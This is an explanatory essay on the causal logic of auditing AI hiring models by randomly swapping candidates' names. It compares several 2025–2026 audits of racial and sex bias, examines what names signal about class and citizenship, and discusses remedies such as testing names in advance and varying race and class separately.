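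The coin flip prevents confounding because nothing about an application can affect how the coin lands. In the causal graph, no arrow enters the sex stated on the form, so there is no back-door path to block. In the omitted-variable formula, the imbalance δ is zero for every other feature of the applications, recorded or not, apart from chance differences that shrink as the batch grows.

### The effect of a changed name

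Most audits of hiring change a name. Let Y(b) be the decision on an application if its name suggests a Black candidate, and Y(w) the decision if its name suggests a white one. If the auditor assigns the name Z at random, then

E[Y | Z = b] − E[Y | Z = w] = E[Y(b) − Y(w)]

The right-hand side is the average effect of perceived race at the moment of decision, which Gaebler and colleagues tried to estimate for prosecutors without an experiment. It leaves out anything that happened to candidates earlier. It is also an average over the applications the auditor chose to send, which may differ from those an employer really receives.

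Researchers have long tested employers by answering job advertisements with invented résumés. In a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer might notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, but an auditor can run a model on each version separately and see both outcomes, Y(b) and Y(w), for the same application. Comparing these outcomes across applications can reveal opposite effects that cancel out in the average, which records of past decisions cannot show.

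Models can give different answers to identical prompts. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that three commercially hosted models returned the same score only 35% to 56% of the time when a prompt was repeated exactly. An auditor therefore has to measure this variation before attributing a changed score to a changed name.

A badly arranged experiment can also bring confounding back. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the schedule for pairing names with applications gave Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, Black names appeared to lower a candidate's rating by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When Vohra and Ravikiran assigned the names evenly, the difference was +0.01.

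### Three audits of hiring models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether instructions to avoid bias still work when a prompt resembles a real hiring task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compares models released over three years. Vohra and Ravikiran ask whether the format of the question changes the result.

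| | Karvonen and Marks | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to releases of April 2026 | Five models released by 2026: Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Applications | Real IT résumés and short written scenarios | 24,024 pairs of invented profiles per model, matched to real entry-level vacancies | 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage; 40,726 requests in all |
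| Task | Decide whether to interview, with instructions to avoid bias | Answer yes or no to a phone interview | Rate, shortlist or rank |
| Result for race | Under 2 points with simple prompts; up to 11 points in favour of Black candidates with company details | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points; later models ranged from no clear gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names | No difference survived correction for the number of tests |

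The results for sex were similar. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Any gaps that Karvonen and Marks found also favoured women.

The clearest conflict in sign is between GPT-3.5 and its successors. Gao and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers changed how they trained models after 2023, but GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in their study, so they can't separate the effect of its date from that of its other peculiarities. Even results for GPT-3.5 alone are inconsistent. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, of which one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found none.

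Among the newer models, the audits differ more in the size of the gap than in its direction. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names raised hiring ratings by 0.047 points (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), but the result was not significant after their correction. Both 2026 audits in the table tested Qwen3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points, and Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate for its ratings is in the same direction, although the confidence interval touches zero. In Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, white men's names scored lowest in all four results that remained significant after correction, but the highest and lowest groups differed by less than three points out of 100.

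The job context explains some of the difference in size. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, location and company culture to the prompt, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. They suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text was responsible, but removing it left the gap about as large in three commercial models. Asking those models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

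The same small preference can also produce very different gaps in yes-or-no decisions. If a name is worth one point, it changes the decision only for candidates within a point of the cut-off. An audit could therefore find a large gap if many of its candidates are borderline, and no gap if few are. The three audits used different candidates and standards, so this may explain some of their disagreement.

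Vohra and Ravikiran followed up a study of charitable aid in which models favoured Black claimants when rating requests individually but penalised some minority claimants when ranking them side by side. They did not find that reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study for hiring, but not for lending or triage. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect of race or sex they measured.

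Some formats also make the test obvious. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence of racial fairness. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the comparisons by race as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the requests about a single application. This is somewhat reassuring for audits like Gao and colleagues', which show a model one candidate at a time.

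### What a name swap leaves out

Changing only the name holds the rest of the application fixed, including features that sex or race may have shaped. Suppose a screening model ignores names but lowers a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points if they have taken a career break. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have taken one, and the two groups are otherwise alike, women's interview rate will be four percentage points lower than men's, but a name swap will show no effect.

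An auditor can also randomise the career break, and would find that a break loses a candidate 20 points. But this experiment covers only the second half of the path from sex to break to interview. The auditor also needs a causal graph of the applicants' lives, showing why more women take breaks, to say how much of the four-point gap is an effect of sex. Whether the employer may count breaks is a separate question, as it was for Duke Power's diploma requirement.

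Education can carry a signal in the same way. Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added membership of a college alumni network. When the prompt included details about Meta, the open models they tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks tried to choose colleges of similar standing, but concede that a college may also signal prestige or region.

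Wording is harder to control because it runs through the whole document. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* discusses evidence that employers can infer a candidate's sex from the language of an anonymous résumé. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), other researchers found that nine open models could also infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details. If an experiment puts a woman's name on a résumé written by a man, it therefore tests that name in combination with a man's prose.

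The experiment also can't show whether the decisions used to train the model were fair. In the two-department example, the model favours women by three points, although it learned from the decisions of committees that penalised them by five.

Finally, people may act on the model's output. Suppose a model recommends half of the men and half of the women, and recruiters interview 90% of the recommended men but only 70% of the recommended women. The model passes the audit, but 45% of men and 35% of women get interviews. The output can also influence recruiters in ways that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 invented résumés and found that the evaluative language changed with the name, without consistently favouring any group. An auditor would have to run an experiment on the recruiters to learn whether this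 affects hiring.

### What does a name signal?

Random assignment ensures that the name caused the difference in decisions, but it does not show which feature of the name caused it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) formally states the usual assumption that changing only the name has the same effect as changing race. Surveys of how people interpret names make this assumption doubtful.

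Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements from 11,530 Americans. Respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Even when they were told a candidate's education, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities.

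A name swap that also changes perceived class can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a model raises the interview rate by two points for Black candidates over white candidates of the same perceived class, but lowers it by five points for anyone it classifies as lower class. In Morla and colleagues' survey of ten volunteers, 56% of the ratings of Black names indicated lower status, compared with none for white names. If the model classified names at the same rates, swapping a white name for a Black one would change the interview rate by 2 − 0.56 × 5 = −0.8 points. The auditor would report a penalty for Black candidates, even though the model favors them over white candidates of the same perceived class.

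Morla and colleagues asked different models about the same names. One model classified 93% of the Black names as lower status, and another classified none of them that way. With the same two preferences, the measured effect would be about −2.7 points for the first model and +2 for the second.

There is evidence that this problem is less serious in practice. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analysed employers' responses to 76 first names and found no significant differences between names of the same race and sex. If class mattered much, employers should have responded differently to names that suggest different classes. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, also defend the method with an audit that used many aliases. Vohra and Ravikiran's models responded very similarly to different names within a group. These comparisons suggest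 that the peculiarities of particular names matter little, but they can't detect a class stereotype that employers or models apply to every Black name.

Names can also suggest national origin, and they can suggest age because first names go in and out of fashion. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, found that Americans were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a white name. Morla and colleagues do not attribute any result for Hispanic names to race alone, because their volunteers judged people with those names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings.

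### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is to test names before using them. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues have published ratings of 600 full names for perceived race, income, education and citizenship, so a researcher can choose names that differ in perceived race but match on the other three. But matching can weaken the signal of race. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, and Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. If a model identifies only a third of the Black names as Black, and responds only to perceived race, a true effect of six points will appear as two.

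Another remedy is to vary race and class separately. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) develops methods for such experiments, including one that measures how signalling race affects access to lawyers at low and high incomes. This design shows whether the effect of a name depends on the stated income, but readers may still interpret the same income differently depending on the name.

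Auditors can also signal race in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests to three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite directions for the racial gap. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black from 99% of the explicit labels but from only 9% to 36% of the first names, depending on the list. The study did not cover hiring, and rewriting a prompt in dialect changes much more than swapping a name does. The results are still a good reason to report each cue separately instead of averaging them.

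With any of these remedies, the auditor still has to decide which effect to measure. If an employer assumes that Black candidates are poor and rejects them for that reason, the class stereotype is arguably part of the racial discrimination, and removing it from the experiment would hide some of the harm. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues leave this choice to the researcher. The choice is a smaller version of the earlier dispute over whether race can be separated from its effects.

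### Where a graph is still necessary

A form field for sex avoids most of the trouble with names, because the auditor can change the field and nothing else. For other questions, experiments can replace only part of the causal graph.

| Audit question | What to randomise | What the auditor must still know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to the sex field? | The field | Nothing about how applicants acquired their other characteristics |
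| Does the model discriminate by perceived race? | Names, preferably along with other cues | What else each cue signals, and whether that counts as part of race |
| How does sex affect the score through career breaks? | Breaks, to find how the model responds to them | A graph of how sex affects breaks and what else affects both |
| Did past decisions discriminate? | Nothing, since the decisions are over | A graph that includes the decision-makers' unrecorded reasons |
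| Do recruiters using the model discriminate? | Names on the applications that recruiters see with the model's output | That recruiters behave as usual during the test, and what the names signal |

An auditor should run these tests with the employer's own prompt, vacancies and applicants, because the audits above show how much results can depend on them. Even then, finding that a name swap has no effect can rebut only a claim of disparate treatment by the model. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. If such a claim concerns disparate impact, the court will also need to know which features lowered those applicants' scores and whether the job justified using them.
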